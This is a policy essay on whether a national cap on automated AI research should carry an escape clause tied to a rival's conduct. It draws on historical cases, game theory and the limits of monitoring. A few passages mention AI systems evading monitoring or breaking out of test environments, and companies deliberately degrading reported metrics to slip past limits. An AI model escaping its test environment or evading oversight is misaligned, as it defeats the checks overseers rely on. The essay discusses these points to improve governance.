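Britain and France were at war, and each seized neutral ships that traded with the other. Napoleon's Berlin and Milan decrees outlawed trade with Britain, and Britain's Orders in Council blockaded French-controlled Europe. The United States had tried an embargo on all foreign trade, then a ban on trade with Britain and France. Neither policy changed the two countries' behaviour, and both hurt American merchants. According to NCpedia's *Macon's Bill Number Two*, Congress wanted to shift the burden of this trade retaliation onto the British and French.

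In May 1810, the U.S. Congress passed *Macon's Bill No. 2*, which reopened trade with Britain and France. If either country revoked or changed its edicts before March 3, 1811, so that they no longer violated American neutral commerce, the president was to proclaim that fact. If the other country did not do the same within three months, the trade ban would revive against it alone. The law therefore started a restriction when one foreign state complied, whereas an AI escape clause ends a restriction when a foreign state does not. Both depend on an official finding about foreign conduct. Congress did not specify what evidence the president needed or how he could withdraw a mistaken proclamation.

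Napoleon read the law in a newspaper that the American minister in Paris had passed to the French government. He had his foreign minister, the Duc de Cadore, send a letter rather than issuing a decree of repeal himself. The letter, dated August 5, 1810, announced that France's decrees were revoked and would have no effect after November 1, on the understanding that Britain would withdraw its orders or the United States would make Britain respect American rights. A few days earlier, Napoleon had remarked that France was committing itself to nothing. On the day of the letter, he also signed a secret decree confiscating American ships and cargoes that France was holding.

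President James Madison had reason to be careful, because in 1809 he had reopened trade with Britain on the promise of a British envoy, David Erskine, and Britain had then disowned the deal. In the summer of 1810 he instructed his minister in Paris that France must provide for returning the property it had seized before the United States acted on any repeal of the French edicts. France refused to return it. Madison nevertheless declared on November 2, in *Proclamation—Suspension of Prohibition of Trade with France*, that the edicts had stopped violating American commerce the day before. He told Thomas Jefferson that he hoped this would leave the country with only one quarrel at a time. The U.S. State Department's *Napoleonic Wars and the United States, 1803–1815* notes that he accepted the French offer publicly despite his private scepticism, and so moved the country closer to war with Britain.

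The ban on British trade returned in February 1811, and French seizures continued. In early 1812 French warships burned American vessels at sea under the decrees Madison had declared repealed. In March the French government insisted in a published report that the decrees still applied to countries that submitted to British rules. When the American minister asked for proof of repeal, the French foreign minister, by then the Duc de Bassano, produced a decree dated April 1811 and claimed that Washington had received it a year earlier. Napoleon's correspondence suggests that someone backdated it.

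Britain refused to lift its orders until France had really repealed its decrees, so Madison had to defend a finding that the British could see was false. Congress declared war on Britain in June 1812. About two days earlier, the British government had announced that it would suspend its orders, but the news took weeks to cross the Atlantic.

The law had some effect on Britain, where manufacturing towns that were losing the American market petitioned against the orders and helped to end them. Hunger at home and fear of an American war also pushed the government to give way. Other quarrels, including the British navy's seizure of sailors from American ships, contributed to the war. But France gained the benefit of the clause within three months by sending a letter, while Britain took more than a year to respond to the economic pressure.

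If Country B wanted Country A's cap to stay, it could copy Napoleon. It could announce limits on its own automated research, on the understanding that other countries did the same, and continue in secret. Officials in Country A who had staked their reputations on the cap might accept the announcement. Officials who wanted to race could just as easily treat a Chinese company's boast about its new model as proof that the clause's condition had been met.

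Companies would have reasons to interfere too. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects businesses with a stake in AI to try to satisfy any condition that would relax a limit, whatever its purpose. For example, a company in Country A might publish research that helps Country B reach the trigger score. Finke adds that other groups might work to keep a limit in place after development has become safe.

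### Preparing for the release

Firms that expect a cap to end will prepare for it. Finke argues that if an agreement has a fixed expiry date and developers are confident that governments will not renew it, they can use the waiting time to prepare a larger effort. Governments would then have to restrict the preparation as well, which is harder to enforce. An escape clause has no fixed date, but a company that watches Country B closely could still estimate when the cap will be lifted.

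Gan's model gives a sense of how large the resulting surge could be. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the pace of progress. A company that paused research for two years but kept buying chips would end up with 16 times as much computing power. If it devoted the same share of its chips to research as before, it would restart at about four times its earlier pace.

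Country B would see the new data centres but could not easily tell what they were for, because the same chips serve customers, train models and run safety experiments. It might conclude that Country A had adopted the cap to buy time. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), from researchers at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that rivals who see American AI as a severe threat may take extreme preventive action. According to the paper, American promises of restraint are hard to make credible if rivals are certain that only the United States will gain powerful new capabilities, and easier if rivals are unsure.

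Country B can see from an escape clause, but not from a vague statement of intent, which conduct would lead Country A to resume research. This helps only if Country B believes the trigger is the real one. Country A can make the trigger more believable by limiting its companies' stock of research chips as well as their research.

### The price of passing any restriction

Supporters of the clause can reply that the real alternative is no restriction at all. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* parodies the usual objection to a pause in an imaginary exchange where a supporter proposes an agreement with China and the opponent keeps answering that a one-sided pause would give China the lead. An escape clause addresses that fear in the law itself by limiting how long the pause can remain one-sided.

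An escape clause can make a cap easier to pass and still leave less restraint than a cap with no exit, depending on how many rivals can trigger it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislature has a 20% chance of passing a cap with no exit and a 60% chance of passing one with an escape clause, and that it would not repeal either within three years. Suppose also that each rival independently has a 73% chance of not triggering the clause in that time. The cap with no exit then has a 20% chance of being in force three years later. The cap with an escape clause has a 44% chance (0.6 × 0.73) if only one rival can trigger it, but a 12% chance (0.6 × 0.73⁵) if any of five can.

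The clause might also win over fewer supporters of a pause than its drafters hope. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, almost nobody wants a one-sided pause. It quotes the activist group PauseAI, which wants a treaty that China signs, and the researcher David Krueger, who wants companies to agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world. Both want agreement before a pause begins, whereas a cap with an escape clause begins before China has agreed to anything. Senator Slotkin's call for an immediate American pause is the kind of proposal the post describes as rare.

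### Conditional restraint between rivals

A rival that wants Country A's cap to last has a reason to stay below the trigger, which the objection overlooks by treating the rival's conduct as fixed. The strength of that reason depends on what the rival would lose if the cap were lifted. Kennedy's 1963 pledge helped produce a treaty within weeks, while Gorbachev's threat to resume nuclear testing had no such effect on the Reagan administration, which preferred that both sides test.

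The threat to lift restrictions may be weaker in AI than it seems. In Gan's scenario the follower gets most of its early progress from the leader, so lifting Country A's cap would also speed up Country B's research, though it would leave Country B further behind. The threat must also be believable. Gan assumes that a government that catches its rival cheating would find regaining its position worth the extra cost and risk of disaster, but a president who had spent a year warning voters about automated research might hesitate. Writing the release into law removes some of that doubt.

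Game theorists have studied this kind of conditional restraint in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the usual version, two players each get 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to enter computer programs in a tournament of repeated games. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit-for-tat won again.

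A player who defects once against tit-for-tat gets 5 points instead of 3. Tit-for-tat retaliates in the next round, so the player gets 0 instead of 3 after returning to cooperation. Defecting therefore gains 2 points now and loses 3 later, which is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is below two-thirds. A government that believes automated research could soon settle the contest permanently would expect few further rounds, which is also why race models with a single prize give such pessimistic results.

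Mistakes cause a different problem. Suppose Country A wrongly concludes that Country B has defected, and defects in reply. In the next round, Country B copies that defection while Country A copies Country B's earlier cooperation, and the two keep taking turns defecting. They average 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads both to defect. Over a long enough game, even rare mistakes lower two tit-for-tat players' average to 2.25 points, the same as if they had chosen their moves by tossing coins.

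Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1992 how forgiveness fixes this. They simulated a population of players who made mistakes, and let the more successful strategies spread. Players who nearly always defected did well at first, but a small group playing close to tit-for-tat overtook them. That group was eventually replaced by players using generous tit-for-tat, which always answers cooperation with cooperation and sometimes overlooks a defection. With the payoffs above, it can overlook one defection in three without making it worthwhile for the other player to cheat.

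Country A's clause, which ends the cap after one finding and never restores it, is much harsher than tit-for-tat. Suppose Country B complies fully, but officials have a 10% chance each year of wrongly concluding that it has crossed the clause's threshold. The cap then has a 27% chance of ending by mistake within three years. Requiring a second finding some months later would prevent many of these mistakes, and restoring the cap after a false alarm would limit the damage from the rest.

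Forgiveness costs more in AI than in the game, however, because Country B would keep whatever it had gained by cheating.

Cooperation can still be stable when one act of cheating could matter a great deal, provided each side can detect it in time. In Gan's model, two countries can sustain a joint pause if each gains at least as much from pausing as it spends on the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout. Racing is also stable, so the pause holds only if each country expects the other to comply. Monitoring has to improve as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips and a cheat could catch up faster. In one example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to under six after two years, and the pause stops being sustainable after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to almost 32 months, and doubling the cost makes a pause unsustainable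 from the start. These durations depend on payoffs Gan assumed, but any cap that let companies keep buying chips would face the same problem.

### Osgood's graduated steps

Tit-for-tat begins with cooperation, which is difficult for two governments that distrust each other. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to begin, called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT). One side announces that it intends to reduce tension, then makes a series of small concessions on a published schedule. It invites the rival to respond and continues for a while even if the rival does nothing. If the rival responds in kind, the concessions grow. If the rival takes advantage, the first side responds to that move in proportion and then returns to its schedule. Throughout, it keeps enough strength to defend itself.

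The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the months after Kennedy's 1963 pledge as a trial of this idea. Soviet newspapers printed Kennedy's speech, Moscow announced that it would stop producing strategic bombers, and the two governments agreed on a direct communications link and the test ban. But the Soviet Union probably gave up little by ending bomber production, since it was already relying more on missiles, and the thaw slowed before the end of the year.

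A clearer case came on September 27, 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and remove others from its ships, and asked Moscow to respond. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, without a treaty or inspections. Both governments wanted tighter control of these weapons as the Soviet Union came apart, so neither gave up much that it valued. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises.

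Laboratory games also support Osgood's approach. In experiments by the psychologist Svenn Lindskold and colleagues, players tended to cooperate more when a partner announced conciliatory moves and then carried them out. The stakes were small, so these results are weak evidence of how governments that fear for their survival would act.

A country could apply the method to AI by exchanging information before it limits any research. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China share the locations of their major AI data centres and updates on the capabilities of their internal models. This would prepare for inspections and help each government judge how close the other was to dangerous AI. Country A could then limit automated research to a third of its companies' research computing, and tighten the limit to a fifth and later a tenth as Country B took matching steps. If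 Country B refused, the cap would stay at a third instead of being lifted. Country A's companies would also have less to gain from preparing for the cap to be lifted suddenly.

### Restraint with no exit

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work to defensive research, without requiring the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years, and both countries joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 with no inspections.

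The Soviet government secretly expanded its programme instead, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that explanation plausible. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

An escape clause tied to Soviet conduct would have been little help. For years, American officials would not have had enough evidence to justify invoking it, and the evidence that raised suspicions after Sverdlovsk was disputed. Invoking it would have let the United States rebuild weapons it had given up partly because they added little to its nuclear arsenal. Nixon's advisers also feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make cheap weapons of mass destruction, a risk that existed whatever Moscow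 did. The United States did not resume its own weapons programme after learning of the Soviet one, and it does not seem to have suffered for it.

Automated AI research is harder to give up, because companies and governments expect great economic and military benefits from it. Restrictions with no escape clause could also increase the danger. In Gan's scenario, some domestic rules that slowed the leader made the leader less likely to cause a disaster but raised the overall chance of one. The follower kept racing and caught up late, when AI was most capable and each further step was most dangerous. Nixon did not face a similar risk that a Soviet programme would outmatch the rest of the American arsenal.

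### When the objection holds

A rival controls Country A's policy if the clause is triggered by something the rival would do anyway. For example, a clause that lifted American restrictions if China continued its research would in effect give China a veto, which it could use without changing its behavior. The problem is worse if any one of several rivals can trigger the clause, or if triggering it lifts all the restrictions permanently.

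The objection is much weaker if the clause names one rival and lifts the cap only when that rival has nearly closed a measured gap. A careless state also can't reduce Country A's limits to zero if the clause lets Country A go only as far as the rival has gone and officials can reverse the release. Even then, the clause influences the rival only if the rival wants the cap to last and expects to deal with Country A for years. A rival that would race regardless still determines roughly when the cap ends, and Country A gains only the months before then. Those months are worth having if Country A's researchers use them to make AI safer and the country keeps enough of its lead to avoid having to rush afterwards.

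## What rival conduct should count, and can it be observed?

Country A's officials can act only on what they can observe, and a rival's visible activity is a poor guide to how dangerous its research is. Visible research may be far from producing anything harmful, and a rival can run a serious programme in secret. Five kinds of evidence could trigger the escape clause.

| Trigger | What it captures | How it can mislead | Danger or activity? |
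|---|---|---|---|
| Declared policy | What the rival's government wants others to believe | Officials can promise restraint or boast at no cost | Activity at most |
| Computing power in use | The capacity for large-scale research | The same chips can serve customers | Activity |
| Measured capability of models | What the models that testers can obtain are able to do | Companies keep their best models private or copy a leader's | Danger, if the tests cover dangerous skills |
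| Degree of research automation | The conduct that the cap restricts | Outsiders lack the records, and a company can relabel its work | Mostly danger, depending on human oversight |
| Shrinking lead | Country A's growing vulnerability | Errors in two estimates combine | Neither directly |

### Declarations and computing power

A rival government's declaration should prompt closer investigation, but it is weak grounds for lifting a cap. China's advisers say openly that development will continue, but that does not show how much of the work AI systems do. A promise to stop would prove little more, as Madison discovered with Napoleon's letter. Beijing may also not fully control the companies it speaks for. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers and a changing group of dozens in China. Some of those Chinese companies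 could ignore a limit that Beijing had announced sincerely, and one company's boast need not reflect a national programme.

Computing power is harder to fake because it needs buildings, electricity and chips, but the size of a country's stock shows little about its research. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world had AI computing power equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by May 2026, and the leading laboratories did not use most of it. A company can also change what its chips do without buying any, and its data centres would look the same from the street. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give an example of a company that uses 66% of its computing power to make models more capable when it is under no limits. Under a pacing agreement, it uses 20% for that work and 51% to serve customers.

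A trigger could instead use the size of single training runs, as American laws already do. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 arithmetic operations to define a frontier model. But Anthropic disclosed on December 4, 2026 that it had trained most of the Claude models it released this year with fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimate how much computing power its models need, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic now favours a threshold of 10^25 operations.

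Runs of that size are hard to pick out from other large computing jobs. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore occupy 30,000 chips for a little over three months, and a run of 10^25 would need only 3,000 chips in the same time. With cooling, the smaller run would draw roughly 4 megawatts, far below the 20-megawatt threshold for an AI data centre in Sanders's bill.

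*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for most proposed agreements that depend on checking computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covers most of the year's models but not all, so the largest may have used more computing power. The disclosure weakens a trigger based on single runs more than one based on a rival's total research computing. Anthropic's Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, but he still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments use so much of it.

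### The capability gap in late 2026

Anyone can test a model that a rival has released. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. IFP also uses a lag of about eight months, and expects Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026.

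Other measures suggest a smaller gap. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put China's performance shortfall at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. The figure was around 3% by October, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

On Epoch AI's scale, a model just 3% below the American record would be about five points behind, which is between four and five months of progress at the longer-run pace.

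In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which the news site Axios said had "all but erased" the American lead (*Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, 2026). Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). It came third on Artificial Analysis's broader index, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). It beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published.

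The British and American government institutes then tested Kimi K3 on hacking, a dangerous skill, and found that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A clause triggered by Kimi K3's coding rank would have lifted Country A's cap because the model was good at building websites. The trigger should name the skills that make automated research dangerous, such as running experiments unaided or breaking out of a test environment.

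### Unreleased and copied models

Public tests don't cover the models that companies keep internal. Anthropic's December paper included scores for three internal models, on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the paper, gives the scores as 175.8 for the August model, 181.8 for the September one and 186.3 for the November one. Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, scored 179.4. The newest internal model was about seven points ahead, or half a year of progress at 14 points a year.

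The real American lead is longer than public tests suggest if American companies hold back more than Chinese ones, and shorter if Chinese companies hold back more. Outsiders can't tell which is true, because Chinese companies have published nothing comparable. A company in Country B that wanted to keep Country A's cap in place could delay its releases, and its best model might pass the trigger score months before any foreign tester saw it.

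Kaplan mainly wanted to explain why pretraining loss, the measure OpenAI's Pachocki had proposed, is a poor basis for common limits. Loss does not capture whatever a model gains from later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

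A company can also make its loss look worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that one could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly. 机器之心 adds Kaplan's point that customers don't pay for good loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by spoiling it, whereas making its finished model score badly would hurt its sales.

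Even honestly reported figures are hard to interpret. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, but improvement in general capability scores had not sped up nearly as much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that companies split text into pieces differently and train on different data, which makes their losses difficult to compare.

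Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other kinds of evidence: scores for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up research. He would have independent evaluators inside the companies check this evidence. That could work for American developers, but no Chinese company has to admit American evaluators.

Distillation creates a different problem. If companies in Country B train their models on the answers of Country A's models, Country B's test scores rise because Country A advanced. An escape clause triggered by capability would count this as rapid progress by a rival, although Country B might be unable to go any further by itself.

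Copying is also limited evidence of weakness. A company skilled enough to distil a frontier model may be able to improve it, and the copy can do harm whoever did the original research. Imitation alone is unlikely to make Country B's models better than Country A's at a dangerous skill, so if they ever are, Country B is probably doing more than copying. If the gap between the two countries widens when copying becomes harder, some of Country B's earlier progress probably came from copying. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, describes Chinese laboratories under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation, and puts their possible lag at up to nine months.

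### Automated research and the lead

The degree of research automation is the trigger closest to the conduct Country A restricts, and also the hardest to observe. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out three things a laboratory could report: how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. All three require the laboratory's own records.

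Automation is also more dangerous the less well people supervise it. Country B might let AI run half its research under close human review, while another country automated only a fifth and checked none of it. A trigger that counted only the share of automated work would treat Country B as the greater threat. Lorica expects to watch both the share of automated work and the level of supervision in 2027, and argues that they deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance scores.

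Public evidence is thin even for American companies. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) records that Anthropic's case about its own automation relied heavily on internal tests. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company also had an unreleased model that scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can stand in for its researchers, against 54.8% and 50.3% for two Mythos models, a result nobody could have learned from the models on sale.

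Better records would help if companies agreed to keep them. Dean and Larsen propose that each company log every computing job with its chip-hours, user, model and data, then sort the jobs into research that raises capabilities and everything else. They think a company could cheat the basic version by disguising research as customer traffic. They believe much stricter auditing would leave an error of about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's computing, a company reporting exactly the 10% that Country A allows could be using 16%.

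If a shrinking lead triggers the clause, Country A does not need to know how Country B does its research, and the trigger reflects what Country A fears most about falling behind. But the lead is the difference between two estimates, and it depends heavily on who makes them. Epoch AI (2026) found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in the same period and put it eight months behind. A clause that lifted the cap once the lead fell below six months would have taken effect under Epoch AI's estimate but not under CAISI's.

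Epoch AI also described the four-month lag as an eight-point gap, which would take nearly seven months to close at the longer-run pace of 14 points a year. Drafters would have to settle on the index, the models to compare and the method of converting points into months before anyone had a stake in the answer. They would also have to say whether Country A's unreleased models count. If those models count, Country A's companies can lengthen or shorten the official lead by choosing which results to report.

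### What monitoring can detect

IFP recommends three kinds of monitoring, and only two of them work without the rival's consent.

One way to observe rival conduct is through ordinary intelligence. IFP wants the National Security Agency, the CIA and the FBI to direct collection at Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, research leaders, company computer systems and chipmakers. A joint organisation would hold the results and give all its analysts access to the raw reports, so that they could warn officials of an imminent danger or a broken commitment. Spies and intercepted messages are the only likely source of information about how Country B organises its research. But the information is patchy, and an executive who exaggerates to investors or the government will also exaggerate in intercepted messages.

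IFP also wants the agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep large quantities of computing power and how they use it. Besides spies and intercepts, the agencies would use satellite pictures, infrared sensors that detect waste heat, and records of chip sales. IFP compares this to how intelligence agencies track nuclear material to support international inspectors. The comparison works better for finding chips than for judging what they are used for, since AI chips have many more innocent uses than weapons-grade uranium.

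The remaining proposals concern technology that would let one country check another's computing without learning its secrets:

- Meters on a data centre's power supply could show what type of work is running.
- Secure devices in the chips could report on how their owner uses them.
- Checkers could rerun a small sample of jobs to confirm that they match the description.
- A trusted AI system could inspect private records, report only whether the owner had kept the agreement, and then erase its memory.

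All four depend on the rival's cooperation, and none is mature. IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on the problem. It proposes a public-private consortium, a demonstration data centre and a contest in which teams make mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected. IFP thinks that until the technology exists, a reliable agreement would need intrusive measures such as mass inspections.

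Scher and colleagues similarly think that inspectors will probably need continuous physical access at first to learn what a country's chips are doing.

Without Country B's consent, Country A could therefore detect most very large data centres and test any model that Country B's companies released. It could also estimate total chip supplies, though less accurately where chips are smuggled. It could not reliably tell automated research from other work, and it might miss a site of a few thousand chips. The observable triggers mostly track activity, while the one closest to the danger requires evidence that only the rival has.

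### How often would an alarm be false?

Even good detection can produce mostly false alarms when the target is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that Country B is running a programme that would trigger the clause. If the programme exists, Country A's agencies report it 80% of the time. If it doesn't, they wrongly report one 10% of the time.

In 1,000 hypothetical cases like this, Country B has the programme in 200, and the agencies report it in 160 of those. They also report it in 80 of the 800 cases where it does not exist. So 160 of the 240 positive reports (67%) are correct. If each positive report lifted the restrictions, one time in three they would be lifted because of a programme that did not exist.

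Now suppose Country B is less likely to cheat, and the chance of a programme is 5%. In 1,000 situations, the agencies correctly report 40 of the 50 programmes and wrongly report a programme in 95 of the 950 situations without one. Only 40 of the 135 reports, or about 30%, are right, even though the agencies are as skilled as before.

An official who initially put the chance of a programme at 50% would conclude from the same report that the chance was 89%. Two honest people could read the report and disagree about whether to lift the cap because they started with different opinions of Country B.

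Repeated reporting makes a false alarm more likely. If the agencies report once a month, with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 72%. A clause that lifts the cap after a single positive report would therefore probably lift it within a year, even if the rival had done nothing.

Drafters could require two separate reports. With a 5% starting chance, two positive reports with independent errors would be right 77% of the time, compared with 30% for a single report. But the agencies would catch only 64% of real programmes rather than 80%, so a secret effort would more often go unanswered. The gain in accuracy also depends on the reports being independent. A test of a released model and a satellite picture can be wrong for different reasons, but two agencies reading the same intercepted message are likely to make the same mistake.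 Nobody knows the error rates for AI monitoring, and they could be worse than those assumed here. The accusation that China tested a nuclear weapon in 2020 shows how long one ambiguous signal can stay in dispute, even in nuclear test monitoring, which has decades of practice behind it.

### The missile gap

American estimates of Soviet missiles between 1957 and 1961 contained most of these errors. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on the same type of rocket. A year later, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in service in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. The figures reflected what Soviet industry could build if the government gave it priority, and nobody had seen a missile ready for use outside the test site.

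The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He had few and wanted the Americans to think he had many. The US Air Force, which ran the American long-range missile programme and wanted more missiles, tended to give the highest estimates of Soviet numbers, while the Army and the Navy usually gave lower ones.

American U-2 spy planes photographed parts of the Soviet Union without finding the expected missiles, but they had not covered the whole country, so people who believed in a missile gap could say the planes had missed them. On May 1, 1960, Soviet forces shot down the U-2 pilot Gary Powers before he could photograph Plesetsk, where the Soviets were installing their first operational missiles. The shootdown ended the flights over Soviet territory while John F. Kennedy was campaigning for president on the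 missile gap.

Satellite photographs began to arrive that August, but the agencies' estimates remained far too high for another year. In June 1961 they still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. In September, after better photographs, they lowered it to between 10 and 25, which was still several times the real number.

A clause triggered by Soviet missile capacity would have lifted an American restriction in 1958, and one triggered by Soviet boasts would have lifted it soon afterwards. A clause that required photographs of 50 finished launchers would have kept the restriction in place throughout. Drafters of an AI clause can also demand evidence of the conduct itself, but it will be harder to collect than satellite photographs of missiles on launch pads, because an AI system designing its successor looks like any other job in a data centre.

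## Who should decide, and how much should be released?

The legislature that writes a cap can choose who judges the evidence about a rival. It could make the clause automatic, let the president make the finding, keep the decision for its own vote, or ask an expert commission for a finding that the president may reject with reasons. The table compares these options, using American institutions as the example.

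| Who decides | Typical speed | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the clause is automatic) | Immediate | Officials ignoring a trigger that has plainly occurred | Nobody weighs a doubtful or trivial event |
| The president | Days | Delay when the evidence is secret and urgent | The finding follows the policy the president already wants |
| Congress, by expedited vote | Weeks | A release that few legislators support | Members vote by party, on evidence most of them have not seen |
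| An expert commission, with the president free to reject its finding | Months | A release that nobody independent has examined | The president ignores the commission or fills it with allies |

An automatic clause works best for events that nobody disputes, such as an announced nuclear test. A rival's progress in AI is rarely that clear. If the law names no decision-maker, a company could declare that the cap had lapsed because Country B was continuing its research, and resume its own. Prosecutors would then have to charge the company, and a judge without access to most of the intelligence would have to decide, perhaps years later, whether the company was right.

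A vote in Congress can be quick if the law sets a deadline and limits debate, so that a minority in the Senate cannot block it. But whether Congress votes to approve a release or to stop one matters more than the speed. If both houses must approve a release, the cap stays when Congress does nothing. If a release goes ahead unless Congress objects, the president can veto the objection, and opponents then need two-thirds of each house. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto.

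A commission takes longest, but its members could hold security clearances, read the intelligence and publish a conclusion that the president would have to respond to. American trade law already separates the finding from the remedy in this way. Members would be hard to recruit for an AI commission, because many people who understand frontier research work for the companies the cap restricts or own shares in them.

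A cap that begins by treaty raises the same choice. In Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?*, the policy analyst Dean Ball asks advocates of a pause who would decide that its conditions had been met, and what would happen if the United States thought so and China did not. A domestic law avoids that disagreement because only one government has to be satisfied, but that government may not be impartial.

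### Pakistan and the Pressler Amendment

In the 1980s, American presidents had to certify a fact about Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme while they badly wanted a particular answer. The United States was sending aid through Pakistan to Afghan rebels fighting Soviet troops, and American intelligence agencies knew that Pakistan was working on a bomb.

According to declassified papers in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, President Reagan's administration sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Pakistan's ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, in July 1982. Walters had evidence that Pakistani agents were giving designs for bomb components to buyers in several countries, who would have the components made. Zia first conceded that the information must be true, then denied everything. In December, Secretary of State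 George Shultz warned Reagan of "overwhelming evidence that Zia has been breaking his assurances".

Three years later, Senator John Glenn and others in Congress tried to make further aid depend on the president certifying that Pakistan neither had nor was developing a nuclear weapon. Reagan could hardly have certified that honestly. The White House and its supporters won a weaker version, known as the Pressler Amendment after Senator Larry Pressler, one of its sponsors. It required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. Reagan signed it into law on August 8, 1985, as Pressler recounts in a book extract from Penguin India.

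*The correct narrative on Pressler*, an article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, points out that one of these certificates concerned a fact and the other a judgement, and argues that the amendment favoured continued aid. Even the factual certificate left room for interpretation, because a country can make every part of a bomb without assembling it.

Reagan certified Pakistan in 1986. That June, Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency, told the White House that Zia had "lied to us again", this time about how far Pakistan was enriching uranium. In July 1987 customs officials arrested Arshad Pervez, who was trying to buy supplies for Pakistan's enrichment plant, and a court convicted him later that year. Shultz still recommended certification, according to Adelman's memorandum to the president, *Certification on Pakistan* (1987), and Reagan certified Pakistan again. George H. W.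 Bush's administration did the same in 1989, although officials knew that the country had probably crossed some of the lines that earlier administrations had drawn.

In October 1990 Bush could not issue the certificate, and the amendment cut off most American aid, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000). The United States could no longer deliver 28 F-16 fighter aircraft that Pakistan had ordered, Pressler told the Senate (Congressional Record, 1995). Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989, so Washington needed Pakistan much less. Pakistan's programme had also advanced, so the change in American interests may not fully explain the cutoff. But the evidence had been strong for years before any president refused to sign the certificate.

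Under the amendment, aid would stop unless the president made a positive finding, which is the default a cautious drafter would want. That did not help much, because the president also wanted the aid to continue. Certification even gave officials a reason not to learn too much. The Wilson Center's documents show that they feared hearing the truth from Pakistan, because it would have made certification impossible.

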